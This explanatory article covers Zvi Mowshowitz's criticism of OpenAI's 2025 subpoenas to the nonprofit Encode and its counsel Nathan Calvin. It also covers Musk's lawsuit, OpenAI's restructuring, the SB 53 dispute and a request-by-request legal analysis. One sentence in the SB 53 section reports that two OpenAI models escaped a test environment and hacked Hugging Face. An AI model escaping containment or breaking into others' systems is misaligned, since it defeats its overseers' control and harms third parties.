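# Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism of OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to Encode and other nonprofits

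## The lawsuit, the restructuring and the California bill, up to August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI's lawyers issued these legal demands for documents or testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, though neither Encode nor Calvin was a party to the suit. Other critics of OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure also received subpoenas. In two long posts in September and October 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the subpoenas as bad-faith legal pressure on AI safety advocates. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended them as routine.

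Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which is now mostly about AI. He publishes a weekly roundup in which he quotes news and arguments at length and responds to them. The two posts on the subpoenas are part of a separate, numbered series about OpenAI.

By the time the subpoenas arrived, Encode had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring in Musk's lawsuit and was working on SB 53, a California bill to regulate companies like OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Kwon gave the brief as the reason for the subpoenas, while Calvin suspected that the bill had more to do with them.

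### Musk's suit and the plan to restructure

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which it had set up to raise money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed ceiling, any further profit went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. OpenAI (2025) gave this chronology in a court filing to support its claim that Musk's lawsuits were meant to hobble a rival.

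Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that suit in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. The federal complaint grew to twenty-six claims by several plaintiffs. It centred on Musk's donations of more than $44 million, which he said Altman and Brockman had obtained by promising to run OpenAI as a charity. If so, the donations may have created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for that charitable purpose, and OpenAI's shift toward profit would breach it.

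By the autumn of 2024, it was publicly known that OpenAI wanted to change its structure again. It proposed to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interest for shares in the new corporation. OpenAI wanted the change to help it raise money. It said that training GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3, which was only three years older, and that its main competitors could all offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or return their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

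OpenAI objected to the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the best-funded in history. But people in AI safety were worried about the nonprofit losing control, which could happen even if it survived and was rich.

### Encode's brief

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at age 15. By 2025 it had three full-time employees and, by its own count, more than a thousand volunteers in 40 countries. It entered the case after Musk asked the court in November 2024 for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place until trial. He asked the judge to ban agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, ban shared directors between OpenAI and Microsoft, halt the restructuring, and halt business between OpenAI and companies in which the defendants had a financial stake.

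Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that sought to halt OpenAI's restructuring. It did so in an amicus brief, a "friend of the court" filing in which a non-party gives its view on a question before the court. The title of Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), dated 27 December, limits its support to that part.

Encode's argument starts from the rule that a judge weighing an injunction must consider the public interest. Directors of a Delaware charity have a legal duty to advance its charitable purpose, which in OpenAI's case is safe AI that benefits humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance such a purpose against profit, and under Delaware law they owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Encode thought the restructuring would remove two safeguards. The first was the promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop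 competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Encode could not see how a company with investors to repay could legally keep that promise. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity if safety required it, which Altman had mentioned in a 2022 text message. Encode also treated control over the technology as a charitable asset that no payment could replace if the technology was as important as OpenAI believed.

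OpenAI replied that if the restructuring failed, the money and talent would go to competitors that did not share its mission, and that a charity that had fallen behind could not protect anyone. The disagreement was therefore partly about two predictions that don't depend on what Altman once told Musk: whether OpenAI could stay at the front without ordinary investors, and whether it would keep its promises once it had them.

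Two scientists backed the brief in a press release from Encode (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said that OpenAI had taken tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would set a bad example for others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the board was giving up "the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk". In the spring of 2025, former OpenAI employees offered their own brief against the restructuring, but the judge declined it because she found that it consisted of factual assertions that did not help with the legal questions then before her.

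Musk's side consented to Encode's amicus brief, while OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Such consent is a common courtesy and poor evidence of collaboration. Encode also declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode and its counsel had paid for it. This declaration is directly relevant to the later suspicion that Musk was behind the filing, but it does not cover who funds Encode itself.

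In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation after all. By July, the for-profit transition that Musk had sued over was "now-abandoned", according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). OpenAI completed the revised restructuring in October.

### The ruling on the injunction

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), her reasons differ a good deal between requests, and it is easy to confuse her decisions on the merits with those on standing, which is a plaintiff's right to bring a claim.

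On the restructuring, the judge found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion, because someone whose gift creates a trust may sue to enforce it. She called the merits a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction because a plaintiff must show a likelihood of winning. No contract or gift document set conditions on Musk's donations, but there was a series of emails. In a 2017 exchange, Musk refused further funding without a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" She found the emails suggestive, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

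The plaintiffs did worse on their other requests. Musk had no standing to challenge the alleged investment boycott. His company xAI got further but offered little evidence beyond news articles. None of the plaintiffs had standing on the shared directors claim, because both people concerned had left OpenAI's board or its observer seat before the plaintiffs raised it. They also lacked standing on the self-dealing claim, because neither Musk nor his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis was still a member of OpenAI.

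The order was a qualified defeat for Musk. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, stopping a breach of it would be in the public interest, and she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion does "significant and irreparable harm". Her reasoning partly matched Encode's concern with the public interest, although the order does not cite Encode's brief. She offered a fast trial on that claim in the autumn of 2025, but the date later moved to the spring of 2026.

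### OpenAI's counterclaims

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment that included press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers on X, a pretextual demand for company records, lawsuits, letters to state attorneys general and, above all, a "sham bid". The bid was a $97.375 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which Musk's lawyer had sent to OpenAI's board in February 2025 on behalf of xAI and a group of investors, some of whom remained unidentified. OpenAI called the offer a stunt. It came with no evidence of financing, and one of the backers, Ron Baron, had suggested on television that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The board rejected it within days, after paying for legal and financial analysis, and OpenAI counted that cost among its injuries.

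That list of Musk's methods does not include nonprofit critics. But a company that believes a rival is attacking it through every available channel has reason to wonder about others who attack it at the same time, and OpenAI did not know who some of Musk's backers were.

Musk asked the judge to dismiss or delay the counterclaims. On 12 August she refused to dismiss them (Sophia, 2025, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). The surviving counterclaims were unfair competition under California law and tortious interference, which means wrongly disrupting someone else's business relationships (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*). The same ruling ended Musk's racketeering claims.

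The counterclaims could go ahead, but Musk's core claims had priority in the two-phase trial that Gonzalez Rogers had already planned, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft*. This order matters for the subpoenas to nonprofits because evidence that Musk was secretly paying OpenAI's critics would be obviously relevant to a harassment claim, but much less obviously relevant to whether donations made years earlier created a charitable trust.

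### SB 53

Encode and OpenAI also disagreed over California legislation. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mostly on disclosure.

The statute applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers such as OpenAI, which, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single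 incident, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in models they use internally.

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety employees who report a catastrophic danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

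Newsom signed the bill with those terms at the end of September 2025. In August it was still under negotiation. Encode was trying to get it passed, and OpenAI was asking Newsom's office for changes. Calvin told Goldman that during the negotiations he had not wanted to say much about OpenAI's conduct, in case the bill became "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting".

### How a subpoena to a non-party works

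Encode and Calvin were non-parties to *Musk v. Altman*, meaning they were neither suing nor being sued. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure still allows each side to collect evidence from non-parties during discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a US lawsuit.

A lawyer for one of the parties writes and signs the subpoena. A subpoena for documents contains numbered requests for production, each describing one set of papers or messages. The lawyer notifies the other parties and then has someone deliver the subpoena to the recipient. No judge reviews it beforehand, but it carries the court's authority, and a judge can hold in contempt anyone who ignores it without adequate excuse.

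The recipient of a subpoena for documents may comply, negotiate or object. A written objection is due within 14 days, or by the deadline for handing over the documents if that comes sooner. It suspends the duty to produce whatever the recipient has objected to. The side that issued the subpoena must then either give up or ask a judge to compel an answer. The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash or narrow the subpoena.

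If the dispute reaches a judge, the main tests come from Rule 26. The material must be relevant to a party's claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case, which means weighing the likely value of the evidence against the trouble and expense of producing it. Rule 45 also requires the issuing lawyers to take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden, and judges can penalise lawyers who don't. Recipients can also assert privileges. An advocacy group might invoke associational privilege, a First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of its members, donors and internal communications.

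These protections apply only after a subpoena has been delivered. A recipient needs legal advice to object properly, and a three-person organisation can lose time, money and sleep over an overbroad demand even if the sender never goes to court to enforce it. For a large company the same steps are ordinary business, as they were for Meta that August. Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing the bid for OpenAI, so OpenAI subpoenaed Meta for its correspondence on the subject. Meta objected that the request was "overly burdensome", according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*, and that OpenAI should ask the people who had actually joined the bid. OpenAI went to court to compel an answer. Musk's lawyers responded that OpenAI already had the relevant documents from Musk and xAI, and that its demands had no bearing on the current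 phase of the case, according to the Malay Mail (2025). By 29 August a magistrate judge had ruled that discovery about the bid, including Meta's part in it, would have to wait, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

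## September 2025: Mowshowitz's first post on OpenAI's lobbying and its suspicion of its critics

Mowshowitz published *OpenAI #14: OpenAI Descends Into Paranoia and Bad Faith Lobbying* (2025) a month before Calvin made the full demands on Encode public. He accused OpenAI of lobbying dishonestly against SB 53 and of treating its nonprofit critics as fronts for commercial rivals. He considered himself "relatively well-inclined towards OpenAI" by the standards of people who worry about AI. He thought Meta and xAI were much worse, and that Altman was doing a better job than most plausible replacements would. But the events he described in the post lowered his opinion of the company.

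### The letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom about AI regulation. The letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, mentions requirements "being contemplated in California" but never names SB 53. Lehane mainly asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they had signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps AI companies show they are following the EU's AI Act. The agency Lehane had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for capabilities that matter to national security.

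OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI, so under Lehane's proposal it would have satisfied California's requirements before the state enacted them.

An agreement with CAISI does not require a company to carry out SB 53's main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. It lets a federal agency run certain tests, and the results may stay private. The EU code overlaps more with SB 53, but Lehane asked only that companies sign it. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would still have counted as compliant in California, leaving the state attorney general little to enforce. Lehane also wanted smaller developers exempted from requirements that larger companies could meet more easily. If California had accepted both requests, the main duties would have applied only to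 a large developer that refused to sign either the code or an agreement with CAISI.

Under Lehane's proposal, California law would probably not have covered a later dispute over OpenAI's safety commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken those commitments when it released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 had by then made them legally binding, as Fortune (2026) noted.

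The legislature did adopt a much narrower version of the idea. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the state designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own. A developer can then choose to follow those rules instead, but violates the California law if it fails to meet them. The law has no similar provision for the EU code.

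### Objections to the letter, and OpenAI's case

Mowshowitz wrote that Lehane's request was "very close to saying California should have no AI safety regulations at all". That fairly describes its effect for companies in OpenAI's position. He also complained that the letter gave OpenAI's mission as "building AI that benefits all of humanity". The actual mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, benefits everyone. Mowshowitz pointed out that the best way to do that might be not to build it.

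Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, was angrier. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Brundage called the letter "misleading garbage". He considered the EU code imperfect but real regulation, and objected that the letter treated it as equivalent to a voluntary arrangement with a friendly agency. He said OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for the federal legislation it said it preferred. He also thought a sincere author would have discussed how SB 53 differed from the EU code, for instance in requiring more public disclosure. Since the letter did not, he suspected the real strategy was to "make number of bills go down".

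In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote that state legislatures were considering about a thousand AI bills that year, and that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. It said large firms could absorb the cost of complying but startups often could not. It also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would gain if their American competitors had to follow inconsistent ones.

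The worry about a patchwork is reasonable, and some of OpenAI's critics shared it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay from the newsletter Nomads Vagabonds that Mowshowitz cited alongside Brundage's posts, agrees that a good federal framework would be better than separate state laws. But the essay distinguishes between harmonization, which lines up definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, and substitution, in which compliance with one set of rules cancels the other. Lehane asked for substitution, and no comprehensive federal framework existed to take the place of California's. (Several of the essay's supposed quotations from the letter do not match the published text, but this argument doesn't depend on them.)

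Mowshowitz was more reliable on the letter's main request than on the details of the bill. He mistakenly wrote that SB 53 applied only to companies that spent "a full $500 million in training compute". The $500 million refers to annual revenue, according to both the statute and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A startup with little revenue still has some duties if it trains a large enough model, so Lehane's concern about smaller developers was slightly more justified than Mowshowitz allowed, although few small companies train models that large.

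Mowshowitz also dismissed complaints about the bill's burden, arguing that its most expensive requirement, outside audits, had been removed. But the amendments that removed the audits and raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million date from 29 August, more than two weeks after Lehane wrote. Even under the earlier version, the audits would not have begun until 2030.

Mowshowitz and Brundage both read the letter as threatening that companies would leave California. The passage says that a liability regime might push "smaller developers and startups" out of the state, which is a familiar lobbying argument but not a threat by OpenAI to leave. Lehane was right that California can't easily run tests that depend on sensitive national security information, but SB 53 doesn't ask it to. The bill mostly requires companies to disclose their own practices.

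### What OpenAI said about SB 53 a year later

In October 2025, Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that claim started a separate dispute. The letter asked Newsom for an exception that would have left the bill with no real effect on OpenAI. It did not ask him to veto the bill, but in practice the difference is small.

By August 2026 OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post it called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into another company's systems. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation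 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025, and quoted the head of an AI company who thought the proposed rules might also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says, a little more cautiously, that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. The company later backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois under a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become the national standard. In 2025 Lehane had wanted California to defer to federal and European arrangements. In September 2026 OpenAI also endorsed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national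 regulation*. Legislators had cut outside audits, among other things, from SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI's later support for state laws weakens the 2025 letter's claim that a state law of this kind would add little, but it doesn't show that the letter was insincere, because OpenAI had good reasons to change its mind in between.

### The first known subpoenas and the theory of hidden funders

The second half of Mowshowitz's argument rests on a September report by Emily Shugerman in the San Francisco Standard, which he quotes at length. Shugerman reported that the subpoena to Calvin requested documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and communications between Encode, Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. OpenAI had also pursued the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained,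 Subpoenas Nonprofits* reported that, on a call with nonprofits opposed to the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked the backers to "reveal themselves".

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious and ask who was funding a new group that opposed its restructuring, since two of its rivals opposed it too. Musk was trying to stop the restructuring and had asked Zuckerberg to help finance his bid for OpenAI. Meta had separately urged California's attorney general to block the change in December 2024.

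CANI best fitted this theory. It had sponsored a bill, introduced in February 2025, that could have halted the restructuring, but the bill's author abruptly rewrote it. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI and formerly Newsom's chief of staff, then wrote to CANI asking who funded it and whether it was coordinating with Musk. She noted that some of its positions echoed the language of Musk's campaign, as Politico reported in *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025). CANI was too new to have disclosed its funding in tax documents. Its spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied that Musk was paying for it and named two funders, but did not give a full list: Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer turned whistleblower who had died in 2024. Politico found no definite sign of a link to Musk beyond OpenAI's suggestions.

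After trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI filed a complaint with California's Fair Political Practices Commission accusing the group of breaking lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk (Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025)). Some of its evidence was very thin, such as the fact that CANI's president, Jeffrey Gardner, an LSAT instructor in New York, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street and that "Elon doesn't know anything about it", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

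O'Leary's broader argument does not depend on Musk. She told the Standard that advocacy groups present themselves as disinterested while their funders "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". OpenAI was particularly interested in two billionaire philanthropists, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, because both had invested in Anthropic, one of its main rivals. A reader of an advocacy group's work could reasonably want to know about such investments.

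Mowshowitz found the inference from those stakes ridiculous. In his view, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic because he was concerned about AI safety, so OpenAI had cause and effect backwards. He added that Anthropic had not supported Moskovitz on regulation, and that the rules Moskovitz's money promoted would generally hurt Anthropic's business. He made an exception for any part the money played in opposing OpenAI's restructuring, which was the campaign OpenAI was complaining about. But a financial interest is not necessarily a motive, and an investor's stake in Anthropic is not evidence that Musk was behind Encode, the connection OpenAI needed for a subpoena in Musk's case.

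The one documented link between Musk's money and Encode is thin. In 2015, Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. The institute later recommended a $250,000 grant to Encode for general support. It published the recommendation on 1 February 2025 (Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025)), about five weeks after Encode filed its brief. The grant came ten years after Musk's donation and was not for litigation, and the institute listed it openly on its website. The link is a reason to ask Encode about its funding, but not evidence that Musk had bought its support.

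Encode and LASST both said they had neither taken money from Musk nor spoken to him. Their public record supports them. Encode had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about xAI producing nude images of people without their consent, and LASST had criticised xAI for abandoning its status as a public benefit corporation. LASST's Tyler Whitmer said that xAI was the more worrying company on safety. It is difficult to see why Musk would finance complaints against his own company, though secret funding is hard to rule out completely. Both groups had also spoken out against Meta, and it would have been odd for Meta to pay Encode to promote SB 53, which was designed to regulate large AI developers in general. OpenAI's 2026 page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI* still alleges a smear campaign by Musk and coordination with Zuckerberg, but it does not name any of these nonprofits as part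 of it.

Mowshowitz's explanation was that people who fear AI could kill everyone don't need a billionaire to tell them to oppose the restructuring. He overstated the legal support for their position. He wrote that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had found the objections to the restructuring to "absolutely have merit" and that the main question was Musk's standing, but she had accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion and called the merits a toss-up. Mowshowitz also described OpenAI as "suing" nonprofits, when it had subpoenaed them and filed a regulatory complaint against one. His explanation is still the more plausible one, since former OpenAI employees, labour groups and California charities had also objected to the restructuring.

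O'Leary's demand for openness also looks worse given what OpenAI did later. Da Costa reports in *OpenAI Secretly Funded Child Safety Coalition Pushing AI Age Laws* that the company pledged up to $10 million to a child-safety coalition that campaigned for age-verification rules in California, and that nonprofits in the coalition felt deceived when they learned where the money came from.

### Whether OpenAI believed it, and the correction about Lehane

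Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's leaders believed the theory. They seemed too well informed to take it seriously, so he thought it more plausible that they were saying whatever would work. But he also thought that politics makes people believe strange things, and that a company fighting Musk while trying to build superintelligence had every reason to become paranoid. He hoped they were lying, because "it beats the alternatives".

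The case that OpenAI's suspicions were rhetoric rested largely on Lehane. Mowshowitz connected the suspicions with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited money on elections) with more than $100 million in backing. Its representatives had spoken of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. Mowshowitz said Lehane was central to creating the super PAC, and treated it as a partnership between OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

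Later reporting supports part of this. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane was one of several people who advised on setting up the group, and that neither OpenAI nor the PAC denied that he had picked one of its two leaders. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted at the start and had no current involvement. The $25 million associated with OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The company said it had given nothing itself, although the head of an affiliated group had listed OpenAI among his funders. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman later told staff he did not plan to give a second $25 million.

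Mowshowitz also wrote that Lehane no more believed in a vast conspiracy of AI safety advocates than he had believed in the "vast right-wing conspiracy", a phrase Lehane had supposedly coined to dismiss the allegations about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. The claim about the phrase's origin came from Shugerman's article, and Mowshowitz repeated it in October in *OpenAI #15*.

A reader's comment on the October post pointed out that this was wrong. Hillary Clinton appears to have been the first to use the phrase about the Clintons' critics, in a 1998 interview. Lehane's connection to it is a memo from July 1995, four months before the relationship with Lewinsky began. The memo does not contain the phrase, and the conspiracy theories it discusses are ones the right was spreading about the Clintons. The commenter still criticized the memo for lumping some accurate stories, such as Gennifer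 Flowers's, together with unreliable ones, without serious consideration of whether they might be true.

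## October 2025: what the subpoenas demanded, OpenAI's defence and Mowshowitz's answer

On 10 October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Calvin described OpenAI's demands in a thread on X. One Tuesday evening in August, as he and his wife sat down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy had knocked on the door with a subpoena. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI sent two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. The San Francisco Standard had already reported the questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin added that OpenAI had also asked for all his private texts and emails about SB 53 with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

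Calvin had kept this private while the bill was pending because he did not want the dispute to overshadow it. He told Goldman that a LinkedIn post by Lehane also prompted him to speak. Lehane had written that OpenAI "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin, who knew about the letter to Newsom, said he laughed out loud.

Calvin and Encode submitted an objection explaining why they would not hand over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. He had a good argument for refusing, but he went too far when he wrote that OpenAI had "no legal right to ask for this information", because Rule 45 lets a party's lawyers send demands that a judge might later refuse to enforce.

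He did not object to every question. He thought that if OpenAI had only written to Encode's corporate address to ask about its funders and any contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". He was more lenient about funders than Mowshowitz, who thought OpenAI had no business asking for a full list.

### The questions about Musk, Meta and the bid

Kwon replied to Calvin the same day and published the subpoena's nine requests for production so that people could judge its focus for themselves. The requests repeatedly refer to "You or ENCODE", so they apparently come from the subpoena to Calvin personally. Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15* and judged each in a line or two. He called this an amateur legal analysis and said he had used GPT-5 Thinking to help, because he likes to use OpenAI's own model when he writes about OpenAI, to be fair to the company.

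Five of the requests concern possible links between Encode and Musk or his associates. OpenAI asked for documents about:

- any role Musk had in forming Encode (request 1);
- any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit (request 2);
- communications with the same people and organizations on those subjects (request 3);
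- any actual or potential donation, loan or investment from Musk (request 4);
- any part Musk played in an open letter that asked OpenAI to be more open about its restructuring (request 8).

Mowshowitz did not fault OpenAI for asking about Musk's donations. He thought the request for communications was more reasonable than most but still too broad. He could see why OpenAI wanted to know about the open letter and Encode's founding, but objected that it could get the information about the founding from Musk. That is a good argument for asking Musk first, since he was a party to the case and had to answer discovery anyway. But OpenAI suspected Musk of hiding his role, so it would want to check his answers against another source.

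He was much harsher about the request on coordination, which he called "remarkably sweeping and overbroad". He could not see why OpenAI had included Meta, but Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the bid, which explains it. Including the Future of Life Institute is harder to justify. OpenAI listed it separately from Musk and his affiliates, so Encode would have had to hand over its discussions about OpenAI with another AI safety group that had given it a grant, even if Musk had nothing to do with those discussions.

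OpenAI also asked about Musk's February 2025 bid and any other attempt to buy all or part of the company (request 9). Mowshowitz thought the request was poorly worded, probably by accident. He said documents about a takeover would need a strong confidentiality order, and predicted that OpenAI would find nothing. Confidentiality would matter more for an actual bidder than for Encode. The bid was central to OpenAI's counterclaims, so this request was at least on topic, and if Encode had no such documents, it could easily say so. The same is true of most of the questions about Musk.

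### Encode's funders and associational privilege

In request 5, OpenAI asked for documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, including the name of every contributor and the amount and date of every contribution. The documents only had to be "sufficient to show" this, so a spreadsheet might have been enough. But OpenAI set no minimum amount or starting date, and it did not limit the request to donors connected to Musk, a competitor or the lawsuit. Mowshowitz concluded "No way", mainly on the ground of associational privilege.

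The privilege dates from 1958, when the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to reveal its members' names. Members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and the Court thought fear of this would drive people away. In 1976 the Court extended the same concern to donors, because a person's payments can reveal as much about their beliefs as their memberships do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021).

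Mowshowitz cited two later cases. The more useful one for Encode is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, from the federal appeals court that covers California. Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, the state's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, asked its official backers for every document mentioning the measure that the backers had sent to or received from any third party. The trial judge ordered the backers to produce some of their internal campaign documents, but the appeals court, in an opinion by Fisher (2010), directed the judge to protect those documents.

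Under the test in that opinion, the group that objects must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant to the case, that it has tailored its request carefully, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. This is stricter than the ordinary relevance standard in discovery. Fisher noted that the privilege applies even when everyone in the lawsuit is a private party, so it didn't matter that OpenAI is not a government. The backers of Proposition 8 had also chosen to join their lawsuit as defendants, while Encode was not a party to Musk's.

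The ruling protects only private discussions of strategy and messages among the core group running a campaign, not attempts to win support from outsiders. The group must still provide some kind of list of what it is withholding, which takes time even if it wins.

The other case, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), is less helpful. The Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. It found a "dramatic mismatch" between the amount of sensitive information collected and the state's aim of detecting fraud, and it did not think that keeping the names from the public solved the problem. But the Court was considering a blanket rule for charities across the state. Justia's summary gives a subpoena as an example of a narrower method that California could have used, so OpenAI could reply that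 it had used that method.

The two cases therefore support Mowshowitz's view that Encode could refuse to list all its donors, but not his description of the request on coordination as "a First Amendment violation", because privilege is a reason to refuse a request. A judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI could overcome it, and Fisher left open whether a more careful request for important evidence might succeed. OpenAI's best chance would have been to ask about donors connected to Musk, as it already had in request 4.

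### Everything about OpenAI's structure

Request 6 does not mention Musk. It covers "the governance or organizational structure of OpenAI" and any actual or potential change to it. Encode had written a court brief on this subject and campaigned on it for months, so the request would have covered drafts of the brief, notes of calls with other nonprofits, and messages from current or former OpenAI insiders worried about the restructuring.

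Mowshowitz asked why this was "any of your damn business", and quoted GPT-5's point that OpenAI already has its own governance records. But OpenAI was asking for its critics' private discussions of those records, which it did not have and which are the documents with the strongest claim to privilege. Mowshowitz came closer to recognising this when he wondered whether OpenAI was looking for inside knowledge.

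Kwon wrote that if Encode had no relevant information, it could "simply respond that way". Encode could do that for the questions about Musk and the bid, but it could not truthfully say that it had no documents about OpenAI's structure.

### The SB 53 request

Mowshowitz considered request 7 the "smoking gun". It begins "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", followed by a long clause, starting with "including", about any involvement by Musk or his associates in Encode's work on the bill.

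The clause about Musk, which Kwon seems to have expected readers to notice, does not narrow the request, because "including" only introduces an example of what the request covers. Encode would have had to produce the same documents without the clause. In the request about Encode's founding, by contrast, Musk's involvement is the subject, so without Musk there is nothing to produce.

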